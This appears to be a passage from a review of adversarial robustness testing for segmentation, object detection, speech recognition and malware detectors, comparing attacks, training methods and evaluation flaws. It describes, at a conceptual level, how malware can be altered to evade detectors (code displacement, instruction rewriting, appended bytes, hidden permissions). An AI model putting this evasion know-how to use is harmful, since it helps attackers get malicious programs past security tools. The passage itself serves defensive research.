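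SEA also has a gap, which Croce and colleagues acknowledge. All its attacks follow the model's gradients, so a model with uninformative gradients could pass the test without being robust. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, thought that DDC-AT's apparent robustness arose this way. They exposed it partly by attacking the backbone's internal features instead of the network's output. AutoAttack, the standard test suite for image classifiers, addresses this problem by including a black-box attack, which doesn't use the target model's gradients.

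*FSPGD* (2025) proposes a black-box attack for segmentation that uses a different model's features to perturb images, then transfers those images to the target. One adversarially trained DeepLabV3 network still had an mIoU of 62.06 under this attack, which was about as damaging as SegPGD in the same test. Transferred attacks help detect uninformative gradients, but this high score doesn't show how well the network would withstand a direct attack.

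### Ten attacks, and the share of adversarial examples

In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 adversarially trained segmentation models with a broader set of ten attacks, all at a radius of 8/255. Six of the attacks maximise a loss within that radius. Four of these came from an earlier version of SEA, and the group designed the other two, which use the Adam optimiser instead of PGD's signed steps. The remaining four attacks search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify nearly every pixel, then clip that change to the radius. Keeping the most damaging result on each image often gave a much lower score than any single attack, and the best attack differed from model to model.

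The most useful experiment by Halmosi and colleagues changed the make-up of the training batches. Xu and colleagues had trained a baseline with three-step PGD on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. Halmosi and colleagues trained the same network with the same settings on entirely adversarial batches. For a PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, this change lowered pixel accuracy on clean images from 91.23% to 79.26% but raised it on attacked images from 0.51% to 39.25%.

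Different groups trained the two models in that comparison. The comparison for SegPGD-AT, a method Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is better controlled because Halmosi and colleagues trained both versions themselves. DeepLabv3 is a second network, and Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes. Each cell gives pixel accuracy on clean images, then under attack.

| Network and dataset | Half-adversarial batches | All-adversarial batches |
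|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 88.19 / 0.19 | 79.12 / 46.15 |
| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC | 88.23 / 0.01 | 79.37 / 48.04 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 91.77 / 0.01 | 83.32 / 69.84 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 91.83 / 0.00 | 84.04 / 68.76 |

In all four settings, models trained on half-adversarial batches failed under changes smaller than one brightness level, much like models with ordinary training, while those trained on fully adversarial batches kept some robustness up to about 16/255. So the proportion of adversarial examples in the batch seems to determine whether these methods work at all. We don't know where between 50% and 100% the change occurs, since the group tested only those two values and found a wider study too expensive. It's also unclear whether half-adversarial batches would still fail with longer training or a stronger attack during training. Gu and colleagues had also trained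 with seven attack steps and reported 17.0 mIoU at 8/255, but they tested with only 100 iterations of SegPGD and didn't release the model.

The result matters for comparisons with image classification because the min-max objective contains no clean examples, whereas a half-adversarial batch optimises an average of the ordinary and worst-case losses. If a model trained on such batches keeps its clean accuracy but has no robustness, we learn little about the min-max objective alone.

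### What pixel accuracy hides

The all-adversarial scores on PASCAL VOC also need careful interpretation, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set. A program that labelled every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of about 74% on clean images and under any attack, which is higher than the robust accuracy of every model in Halmosi and colleagues' study on this dataset. Its mIoU would be only about 3.5%, since one class would score 0.74 and the other twenty zero. The all-adversarial PSPNet trained with PGD did not do much better under attack, with an mIoU of 5.37%. On foreground pixels alone, the PSPNet's accuracy was 40.59% on clean images and 8.15% under attack.

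Even mIoU can stay high when an attack erases small objects, if it pools pixels over the whole test set. Suppose one picture contains a large bird of 9,900 pixels and another a small bird of 100 pixels, and an attack erases only the small bird from the predictions. If there are no false positives, the pooled IoU for birds is 9,900/10,000, or 0.99. Computed separately, the IoU is 1 for the first picture and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Halmosi and colleagues report this average, called image-wise mIoU, alongside the pooled score.

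The table compares Croce and colleagues' smaller UPerNet model with the all-adversarial SegPGD-AT version of PSPNet, both on PASCAL VOC. Each cell again gives the clean score and then the score after all ten attacks.

| Metric | Croce and colleagues' model | SegPGD-AT, all adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 / 71.84 | 79.12 / 46.15 |
| Pixel accuracy, foreground only | 86.39 / 52.99 | 38.46 / 9.06 |
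| Pooled mIoU | 72.09 / 32.79 | 23.27 / 5.88 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 / 13.20 | 36.10 / 13.31 |

Croce and colleagues' model scores much higher on the first three metrics and about the same on the last. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that it learns to protect large objects at the expense of small ones, a pattern they call size bias. They support this with examples in which the attack deletes small birds completely but leaves much of a large one. Size bias may not explain the whole drop. If an attack adds a few stray pixels of a class that isn't in the picture, that class scores zero for the image, and image-wise mIoU falls even though no object has disappeared.

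A driving system that labels the road correctly is still unsafe if it misses a distant pedestrian, who covers few pixels. But Halmosi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that none of the best-known models is significantly robust. Croce and colleagues' models have real but uneven robustness. A model that still labels 53% of foreground pixels correctly after ten attacks is very different from one that labels none of them correctly.

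### Newer attacks on segmentation

Segmentation attacks have continued to improve. Matyasko and colleagues' TsallisPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the pixel's correct class and the attacker chooses $q$. At $q = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ the factor is $p$, so a pixel with $p = 0.01$ keeps a hundredth of its gradient and one with $p = 0.9$ keeps nine tenths. Lower values of $q$ concentrate the attack on pixels where the network is more confident in the correct class. No fixed $q$ was best for every dataset, network and radius, so the attack focuses on those pixels first, gradually raising $q$ from below zero to 1.

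When six attacks each ran for 300 iterations on three datasets, TsallisPGD had the best average rank against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. The others included SegPGD, CosPGD and attacks using two of the losses in SEA. An average rank doesn't show how far any particular model's robustness would fall, and a single attack may still be weaker than an ensemble. But the result does mean that the SEA scores from 2023 are upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

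Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start an attack at pixels where the network is unsure, then spread it to pixels where the network is more confident. They report that training on the resulting images improves robustness. After DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, this claim needs testing with attacks unlike the one used in training, and with a metric that reflects performance on small objects.

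### Detection: three attack losses and a step that was too large

Of the three attacks that Li and colleagues run on detectors, the classification attack gives objects the wrong class or makes them sink into the background, and the regression attack pushes boxes away from their objects. The class-weighted attack raises both losses at once, summed over the $K$ labelled objects in an image,

$$L_{\mathrm{cwa}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\big(l_{\mathrm{cls}}(\hat y_i, y_i) + l_{\mathrm{reg}}(\hat b_i, b_i)\big),$$

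where $\hat y_i$ and $\hat b_i$ are the predicted class and box for object $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that depends on how many objects its class has. The weights are there to stop common classes from dominating the attack, much as the balanced loss does in segmentation.

Earlier evaluators had used FGSM, or PGD with a step as large as the whole radius. The two-pixel example from the beginning shows how badly a step that large can fail. The loss changes by $2\delta_1+\delta_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1\delta_2$, and the radius is 8 levels. With a step of 8, PGD moves from (0, 0) to (8, 8), where the loss is lower than at the start. Both slopes are negative there, so the next step returns to (0, 0), and PGD keeps alternating between these two points however long it runs. With a step of 2, a quarter of the radius, it reaches the maximum at (8, −8) in seven steps.

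Li and colleagues compared step sizes of a tenth, a quarter, a half and all of the attack radius, and found that a quarter did the most damage. They then ran 20 steps of each attack at 8/255 on several versions of SSD, an early object detector. AARD trains an additional network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. MTD trains on whichever of the two loss terms is larger, and CWAT trains on the class-weighted loss. The figures are AP50 scores on PASCAL VOC.

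| Training method | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| AARD | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| MTD | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Adversarial training on the plain detection loss | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

The AARD paper reported an AP50 of 41.5 under the classification attack. Li and colleagues used the released code and weights at the same radius, changed only the step size, and measured 0.7, slightly worse than a detector with no defence. They found that AARD's additional network recognised only large perturbations, so an attack could get past it with several small updates. AARD had kept nearly all its clean AP50, as DDC-AT had kept its clean mIoU, but both methods lacked robustness.

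The other defences did survive stronger attacks, but neither MTD nor CWAT was clearly better than adversarial training on the plain detection loss. Starting with a robust backbone gave much larger gains.

These detection results have had less scrutiny than the segmentation results. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of one algorithm and did not use AutoAttack because it was too slow and partly specific to classification. They also report the three attacks separately. Average precision ranks predictions from the whole test set together, so finding the worst combination of attacks would be difficult in the same way as it is for mIoU in SEA. An AP50 of about 20 is therefore probably a looser upper bound on robustness than the SEA scores for segmentation models.

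Later detection papers don't always test a well-trained defence. *SABER* (2025) presents an attack on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from camera images, and tests it on a "robust" detector. The researchers made this detector by replacing 10% of the training data with PGD examples and fine-tuning for two epochs. If training on half-adversarial batches can leave a segmentation network defenceless, this lighter training probably does little for a detector. The researchers also optimised the adversarial object against the undefended detector rather than the fine-tuned one, so the experiment is a weak test of robustness.

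Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found inconsistent and incomplete evaluations of defences against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker places in a scene. They built a common benchmark with 13 attacks, 11 defences and 11 detectors. It covers patches rather than small changes spread over a whole image, so it can't be used to judge how the AP50 scores above would hold up. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe problems with robustness tests more generally, including mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their AttackBench ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions so that researchers can pick one that works.

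### Have speech defences had comparable tests?

Speech has no standard perturbation limit like the 8/255 used for images. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, called the evaluation of attacks on speech subjective, because the added sound varies and people may or may not notice it. Word error rates from different attacks are hard to compare unless the attackers had similar limits on how they could change the audio.

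*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, a widely used speech recogniser. All the altered recordings were made by attacking an ordinary Whisper-small and then played to the defended versions. The table shows English word error rates for the ordinary model and the version adversarially trained with cross-entropy. The other three versions gave similar results.

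| Attack | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 16.20 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 6.11 |
| Feature attack | 75.43 | 71.26 |

The transferred PGD attack on the waveform never used the defended model's gradients, so it is easier to withstand than the white-box attacks that broke DDC-AT and AARD. Adversarial training seems to have solved the problem if PGD is the only test, but another transferred attack on the waveform produced more than three times as many errors. That attack was VMI-FGSM, a multi-step variant of FGSM designed to transfer well between models.

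The 71.26% in the last row also doesn't show whether the reported robustness survives stronger attacks. For this attack, Liao and colleagues convert the recording into features with a pre-trained speech encoder, change the features by up to 10% of their overall size, and turn the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech. The limit applies to the features, so the waveform may change far more than it would under the small additive noise that the defences were meant to withstand. Some of the errors may also come from resynthesis, which alters the recording even when the features are unchanged. The result shows that these defences don't extend to a different perturbation set, but not how robust the models are within their own.

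A test comparable to those in segmentation would attack the adversarially trained recogniser using its own gradients, with hundreds of steps, several losses and a fixed limit on the added sound. Liao and colleagues ran a different experiment, though others may have run this one. Without such results, a recogniser's low word error rate under transferred PGD is weak evidence of robustness, and the small rise in errors on clean speech, from 4.75% to 5.72%, can't be taken as a measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a recogniser robust.

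## Whether training on simplified changes stops real malware

Malware must still run after it is modified, so computing a change to a detector's input is much easier than making that change in a real program. Many researchers have therefore trained detectors on simplified changes that may not match any program. If the perturbation explanation is right, robustness to those changes won't necessarily extend to real attacks, which makes malware the strongest test of that explanation.

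### What a working program rules out

In the machine code of most PCs, the byte 0x74 means "jump if equal" and 0x75 means "jump if not equal". The two values differ by 1/255, well within the radius of 8/255 usually used for images, but swapping them makes the program take the wrong branch. Other one-byte changes can crash it. Byte values in a program are categories, so the numerical distance between two of them doesn't measure how much the program has changed.

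No algorithm can decide in general whether an altered program still behaves like the original, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by running both on a set of tests and comparing the results. Preprocessing can also undo simple changes. For example, an attacker can add permissions to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists what the app may do, without breaking the app, but a tool that looks for unused permissions can remove them before the detector analyzes the app.

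No general procedure turns an altered feature vector back into a program, so the attacker has to search among programs. The attacker can compute the ideal change in feature space and look for program edits that approximate it, or start with edits known not to break the program and keep the ones that help it evade detection.

### Four reachable vectors

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) represent each Windows program as a list of bits, one for each API call (a function the operating system offers to programs). A bit is 1 if the program contains the call. They assume an attacker can add calls but can't remove any, because removal might break the malware.

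Suppose there are only three features and a malicious program has the vector [1,0,0]. The attacker can add neither, either or both of the two absent features, which gives four possible vectors. The probabilities below are invented, and the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "malicious".

| Vector | Probability of "malicious" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] | 0.90 | 0.11 |
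| [1,1,0] | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| [1,0,1] | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| [1,1,1] | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Suppose a malware program has the feature vector [1,0,0] and an attacker can add either or both of the missing features. Checking all four possible vectors, including the original, solves the inner maximisation exactly, which nobody can do for a deep image classifier. The worst case is [1,1,1], so training should use that vector. A search that adds one feature at a time and stops when neither addition helps the attacker would stay at [1,0,0], because each feature alone makes the program look more suspicious.

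Checking every reachable vector soon becomes impossible as the number of absent features grows. If a program has $s$ of the $m$ features, there are $2^{m-s}$ reachable vectors. Thirty absent features give about a billion vectors, which a computer checking a million per second would finish in 18 minutes. Sixty would take more than 36,000 years. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found 22,761 different API calls in their files. For a program that contains 100 of them, the number of reachable vectors has 6,822 digits.

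Many of those vectors may not match any program. Windows won't start a program that imports a function missing from its libraries, so a vector that combines calls from incompatible versions of Windows may describe a file that never runs. Side-effect features, the extra features that come with added code, can rule out other vectors. If every working piece of code that adds the second feature also adds the third, no program has the vector [1,1,0].

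Besides including unrealistic changes, the additions-only set leaves out some real attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which an Android app stores the name of a suspicious call in encoded form and decodes it only at run time. The app still makes the call, but the detector no longer finds it, so the feature for that call changes from 1 to 0, which the additions-only set does not allow.

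### Searching when there are no small steps

Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted gradient attacks to this discrete space in four ways, each running for 50 steps.

Two of the methods treat each bit as a number between 0 and 1 and move it by 0.02 per step in the direction that raises the loss. A feature whose slope stays positive throughout goes from 0 to 1. The methods then round the results back to bits. Fixed rounding uses one threshold for all features, while random rounding draws a new threshold for each, so a value of 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1. The other two methods move directly between bit vectors. One changes every bit whose slope makes up at least an equal share of the gradient, and the other changes only the bit whose slope predicts the largest rise in loss. Every method restores any original feature it has switched off, and the training algorithm uses whichever vector has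 the highest loss, counting the original as a candidate.

In each training batch, the group replaced all the malicious files with these worst cases and left the benign files unchanged. Because the attacker doesn't modify benign files, this matches the min-max objective, unlike the half-adversarial batches in segmentation.

The table gives the percentage of malicious test files that the detector missed, including those it missed even when they were unaltered. The last column shows results for an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "benign" output instead of its loss.

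| Trained on | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several bits | One bit | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Several bits | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One bit | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
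| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every detector resisted the attack it had trained on. The one trained with single-bit changes let through 7.9% of files under that attack and 99.5% under fixed rounding. All these attacks draw on the same perturbation set, so the perturbation explanation can't account for the difference. The single-bit search was a poor inner maximisation. As Al-Dujaili and colleagues define it, the search can also stall. If switching off an original feature would raise the loss most, the search switches it off, the additions-only rule switches it back on, and the next step repeats the move. This may partly explain why the method showed the network no more distinct malicious vectors over 150 epochs than ordinary training did.

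Random rounding produced about four times as many distinct vectors as ordinary training, and the most robust detector. Four versions per file is a tiny fraction of the possible versions, whose number has thousands of digits, but training on them kept the evasion rate at 7% or less for four of the five attacks. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the number of vectors seen in training predicts robustness, but it does so only roughly. Changing several bits at once produced 3.5 times as many vectors as ordinary training, and 68.4% of files still evaded that detector under the Grosse attack.

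These results show that adversarial training can work on discrete inputs if the search is good. They don't show that it stops malware, because the group altered only feature vectors and never built a program from one.

### Training in feature space against attacks on real programs

Berger and colleagues tested that missing step on Android detectors. They altered 40 malicious training apps, added the results to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated the cycle. They trained some detectors on altered feature vectors and others on apps they had actually modified. They then modified 100 more malicious apps and counted how many each detector caught.

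Drebin checks for particular components and commands, using a linear classifier, and Drebin-DNN uses the same features with a neural network. MaMaDroid computes how often functions in one group call those in another. The feature-space attacks were random noise, which flips features until the detector fails, and a greedy search, which changes features one at a time with a penalty for moving far from the original. The table shows the percentage of modified apps that each detector caught.

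| Detector and real attack | Original detector | Retrained on random noise | Retrained on greedy search | Retrained on the same real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, hidden calls and strings | 65 | 69 | 80 | 90 |
| Drebin, encrypted strings | 80 | 85 | 78 | 92 |
| Drebin, hidden permissions | 42 | 55 | 53 | 88 |
| Drebin-DNN, hidden permissions | 61 | 62 | 50 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid, code moved at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
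| MaMaDroid, code moved using statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

The MaMaDroid result is the clearest. The attack moves code from one part of the app to another and updates every reference to it, so many call frequencies change together. Changing one entry of the feature vector at a time doesn't reproduce this pattern, and retraining on such changes gave no protection.

Training on the simplified changes helped Drebin somewhat, especially against hidden calls and strings. Training with greedy search lowered Drebin-DNN's detection of apps with hidden permissions from 61% to 50%. With only 100 test apps, a difference of a few points could be chance, and the text and tables in Berger and colleagues' paper differ by a few points in places. Retraining Drebin-DNN on the real attack didn't change its detection of apps with encrypted strings either.

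The comparison also favours training on real attacks in two ways. The last column comes from training and testing on the same kind of attack, so Berger and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. Neither feature-space method follows the detector's gradient, so part of the gap could come from a weak search. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had shown how much a weak search can worsen results even when the perturbation set stays the same.

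Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, did compare against gradient-based training. Their detector is a component of a commercial antivirus product. It reads reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspicious program and records its actions, such as the files it opened, the commands it executed and the registry keys it changed. The attacker can add entries of every kind but can't delete any. The attacker can also replace entries consistently, for example by renaming a file everywhere it occurs, except in the list of API calls, where replacement might break the program.

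Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to choose among these changes. At each step, a program called an agent picks whether to add or edit, which of the report's 13 sections to change, and what sort of text to insert. It earns a reward for making a malicious report look benign. The researchers add the altered reports to the training data, retrain the detector for one epoch, and start again with an untrained agent. After 15 rounds, they train a fresh agent against the finished detector on reports that neither has seen. This last step matters because a detector may resist the agents from its training and still fail against a new one.

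The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the agent could make up to 1,000 changes and when it could make up to 2,000. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so both limits are generous.

| Training | Malware or harmless | Which family |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 / 80.2 | 100 / 99.8 |
| Gradient-based | 72.2 / 71.8 | 99.5 / 99.8 |
| AutoRobust | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

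Gradient-based training gave almost no protection, while AutoRobust stopped nearly every attack. Attack success on held-out reports did not quite fall to 0 at 2,000 changes, contrary to the text's claim that it always did. The original table also lists robust accuracy, but this is 100 minus the attack success rate, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A badly tuned baseline would produce the same results, which otherwise seem to strongly support the perturbation explanation. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't report which gradient attack their baseline used, how many steps it took or how large a change it could make. The final agent also used the same transformations that the detector had trained on. The group allowed only changes that a program could cause, but made them by editing the reports, because running every altered program would have taken years. They checked manually, on a few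 programs, that the changes could be made without breaking the malware.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector resists evasion with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability $1-p$. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A failed attack guarantees that resistance only if the agent was the best possible one, and nobody can confirm that from a training run.

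Their analysis of what the detector learned is better evidence of why the method works. They used a separate tool to find the entries that decided each verdict. Before retraining, file entries mattered most, and an attacker can rename files freely. After retraining, the detector that tells families apart relied most on the list of API calls, the only list where an attacker can't replace anything. An image classifier has no such protected input, because an attacker can change every pixel. However, the data contained only three malware families, so a few reliable API calls may have been enough to recognise them. A detector facing hundreds of families may not find equally good clues that attackers can't change.

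### How strong the training attack has to be

The most detailed experiments on working Windows programs are in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023), which used three attacks to alter executable files for both training and testing. The main detector, MalConv, reads up to 2 MB of a file's raw bytes and turns each byte into eight numbers before classifying the file.

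In-place replacement rewrites instructions without changing what they do. It can replace "add 24" with "subtract −24", reorder two instructions that don't affect each other, or swap the roles of two registers (the processor's small storage slots). Displacement moves a block of code elsewhere in the file, connects it with jumps, and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. Both attacks keep a rewrite only if it shifts the detector's internal numbers in a direction that agrees with the gradient of the loss. They use the gradient only to choose among safe edits, not to compute new bytes, so they don't need the missing inverse map.

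The third attack, by Kreuk and colleagues, appends data to the end of the file. It applies FGSM to the model's embeddings of the new bytes, replaces each result with the byte whose embedding is nearest, and repeats.

Lucas and colleagues took a normally trained MalConv and trained it further on batches of eight files, four unaltered and four adversarial. They tested it by attacking 100 unseen malicious files, with up to 200 iterations per file, and repeated everything five times. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold at which the detector flags 0.1% of benign files. Before adversarial training, displacement succeeded 90% of the time, appending bytes 84%, and in-place replacement 26%.

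Training on random edits of the same types helped little. Training on random displacement lowered the attack's success from 90% to 78%, while gradient-guided displacement lowered it to 13%. Random appended bytes lowered success from 84% to 79%, while chosen bytes lowered it to 30%. Random in-place replacement made no difference. Even with a realistic perturbation set, the training attack therefore has to search for harmful changes, as the min-max objective requires.

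The attack search used in training needn't be exhaustive. Lucas and colleagues stopped their displacement attack after 1, 3, 5 or 10 passes through the program during training, and the resulting detectors let through 30%, 16%, 13% and 9% of attacks that could make up to 200 passes. Most of the benefit came early in training. The average success rate of displacement was 21% after 10,000 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch, and 14% after the full epoch of 55,000 batches. Between those two points, the success rate of in-place replacement fell from 15% to 10%, and that of appended bytes fell from 35% to 30%.

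The best single configuration trained on ten passes of displacement for the whole epoch, with files allowed to grow by 1%, 3% or 5%. It cut displacement's success rate from 90% to 5%. The best detector trained only on in-place replacement cut that attack's success rate to 6%, and the best trained only on appended bytes cut that attack's to 30%. Lucas and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained a different detector, AvastNet, on displacement and in-place replacement.

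Training on stronger attacks sometimes made models worse. Training with appended data of up to 1% of the file size reduced the attack's success rate to 30%. When the researchers also trained on additions of 3% and 5%, the success rate rose to 94%, higher than before adversarial training, because the detector had lost most of its ability to tell unaltered malware from benign files. Nafez and colleagues found a similar effect on video, where training with a larger perturbation radius ruined performance even on clean inputs.

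Training on half-and-half batches produced malware detectors that withstood the full-length attack, whereas in segmentation the same mix left networks with practically no robustness under strong attacks. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why, but a malware attacker has far fewer moves available than someone who can alter every pixel. The malware tests may also have been easier. Each attack used one kind of transformation on unpacked (not compressed or encrypted) 32-bit files, and an attacker who combined several kinds might do better than one who used any single kind.

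### When training on one change stops another

A defender rarely knows what the next attack will look like, so a detector's gains against attacks it hasn't seen matter at least as much as the 5%. The table below gives the percentage of attacks that succeed after a full epoch of training. The rows for displacement and in-place replacement are averages over detectors trained with different numbers of passes.

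| Trained on | Displacement | In-place replacement | Appended bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 90 | 26 | 84 |
| Displacement | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| In-place replacement | 81 | 10 | 83 |
| Appended bytes, up to 1% | 66 | 16 | 30 |
| Invalid byte changes, 1% | 67 | 22 | 54 |
| All three real attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 |

Training on displacement helped against both other attacks, while training on in-place replacement hardly helped against any other attack. Lucas and colleagues attribute the benefit to bytes chosen for their effect on the detector. Displacement fills its gaps with such bytes and the Kreuk attack appends them, so a detector trained on either attack may learn to give less weight to unusually influential bytes in general. In-place replacement has much less choice in which bytes it writes.

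To test this idea, they trained on changes that ignore the rules of executable files. Their Greedy method finds the 1% of bytes that most influence the verdict, regardless of where they are in the file, and overwrites each with the value that looks most harmful to the detector. The resulting file almost certainly won't run. Training on these files still lowered the success rate of all three real attacks, although only from 26% to 22% for in-place replacement.

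This is the best evidence in these studies against a strict version of the perturbation explanation. The comparison between Greedy and the Kreuk attack is especially useful because both use FGSM to choose byte values and both have a limit of 1%, but only the Kreuk attack leaves a working program. As expected, training on the Kreuk attack gave better protection against appended bytes, which succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 54% after training on Greedy. Displacement, which neither detector had seen in training, succeeded 66% and 67% of the time, so training on valid examples made no visible difference. It helped modestly against in-place replacement, which succeeded 16% of the time compared with 22%.

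Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend training on all the changes an attacker can actually make, and only on those. They cite a 2023 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues as evidence that realistic attacks can harden models much more effectively in domains with a gap between feature space and problem space. The Greedy results are compatible with that claim, but they show that training on unrealistic changes can also help. Lucas and colleagues don't recommend Greedy training, because it harmed detection of unaltered malware more than training on any of the three real attacks did.

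Berger and colleagues' other experiments show that training on real changes doesn't always help against other attacks either. The original Drebin caught 42% of apps with hidden permissions. Retraining on encrypted strings, a real attack on the app's code, raised this to 51%, slightly below the 53% and 55% from the two feature-space methods. Retraining on hidden calls and strings, another code attack, raised it to 75%. With Drebin-DNN, retraining on either code attack lowered detection of apps with hidden permissions by 7 points. Encrypting strings often leaves Drebin's features unchanged because Drebin doesn't check for many of the strings, so a detector may learn very little from this attack even though it is real.

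Training on several attacks seems safer than looking for one that covers the rest. Lucas and colleagues' combined detector, trained on three different real attacks, came close to the best specialised detectors against displacement and beat the specialised one against appended bytes. Against a separate collection of attacks, which make edits such as renaming or adding sections of a file, it caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector, but still missed about half.

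## Training cost and the choice of starting weights

The computation that adversarial training needs depends on how much computation it takes to make each adversarial example and how many examples the model has to see. For images, a simple rule gives the computation per example, and the number of examples needed depends heavily on the starting weights. The rule doesn't hold for malware, because rewriting a program so that it still runs takes far longer than computing a gradient.

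### Counting passes through the network

A PGD attack with $k$ steps adds $k$ forward-backward passes to the one that updates the weights. If one ordinary epoch counts as one unit, $E$ epochs of adversarial training cost

$$C = E\,(k+1).$$

Croce and colleagues give the same factor of $k+1$ for a $k$-step attack. If one ordinary epoch takes one unit of compute, an ordinary run of 50 epochs takes 50 units. With a five-step attack, 50 epochs take 300 units and 300 epochs take 1,800, or 36 times as much as the ordinary run.

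The rule slightly overestimates training time. A backward pass computes gradients for the weights and gradients that are passed back towards the input, but an attack needs only the second kind. If the forward pass and each half of the backward pass take about equal time, which is roughly right for large networks, a program that skips the weight gradients during the attack takes $1+2k/3$ units per epoch. With five steps, an epoch takes about 4.3 units instead of 6.

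Attacking only half of each batch also reduces compute, to $1+k/2$ units per epoch. With three attack steps, this training used 2.5 units per epoch instead of the 4 needed for fully adversarial batches, but it left segmentation networks defenceless.

### Segmentation from ordinary and robust weights

We can't tell from the rule how many steps or epochs a model needs. Croce and colleagues tested this in 2023 by varying both, along with the backbone's starting weights. They used either an "ordinary" backbone, trained normally on ImageNet, or a "robust" one, trained adversarially on ImageNet. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a label for each pixel, always started from random weights.

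The table below shows results on PASCAL VOC for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. All the models were trained at a radius of 4/255, and the attack is SEA. Each cell gives mIoU, then pixel accuracy. The cost column uses the rule above.

| Start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 / 93.4 | 0.1 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
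| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 / 92.9 | 60.8 / 86.7 | 21.0 / 50.2 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 / 93.1 | 59.6 / 86.5 | 16.6 / 44.1 | 0.1 / 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 / 91.9 | 59.0 / 86.7 | 28.2 / 65.3 | 4.7 / 22.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 / 92.7 | 64.9 / 88.6 | 34.6 / 71.7 | 5.5 / 28.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 / 92.8 | 64.8 / 88.6 | 35.1 / 71.5 | 5.1 / 23.7 |

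With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, starting from robust instead of ordinary weights raised pixel accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7%. Training from ordinary weights for 300 epochs reached 86.5%. With five steps, 50 epochs from robust weights again matched 300 epochs from ordinary weights, except for a half-point difference in mIoU at 8/255.

The two-step failure probably didn't come from an attack too short to reach the edge of the allowed set. Each step could change a colour value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels, so two steps could cover a radius of 4 levels.

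Extra attack steps were also a better use of compute than extra epochs. Starting from ordinary weights, training with five steps for 50 epochs took a third as much compute as training with two steps for 300. Robustness was about the same at 4/255, and pixel accuracy at 8/255 was 21 points higher with five steps. We don't know how many epochs two-step training needs, because the ablation has no run between 50 and 300. The longer run also stretched the learning-rate schedule, so it isn't a continuation of the shorter one.

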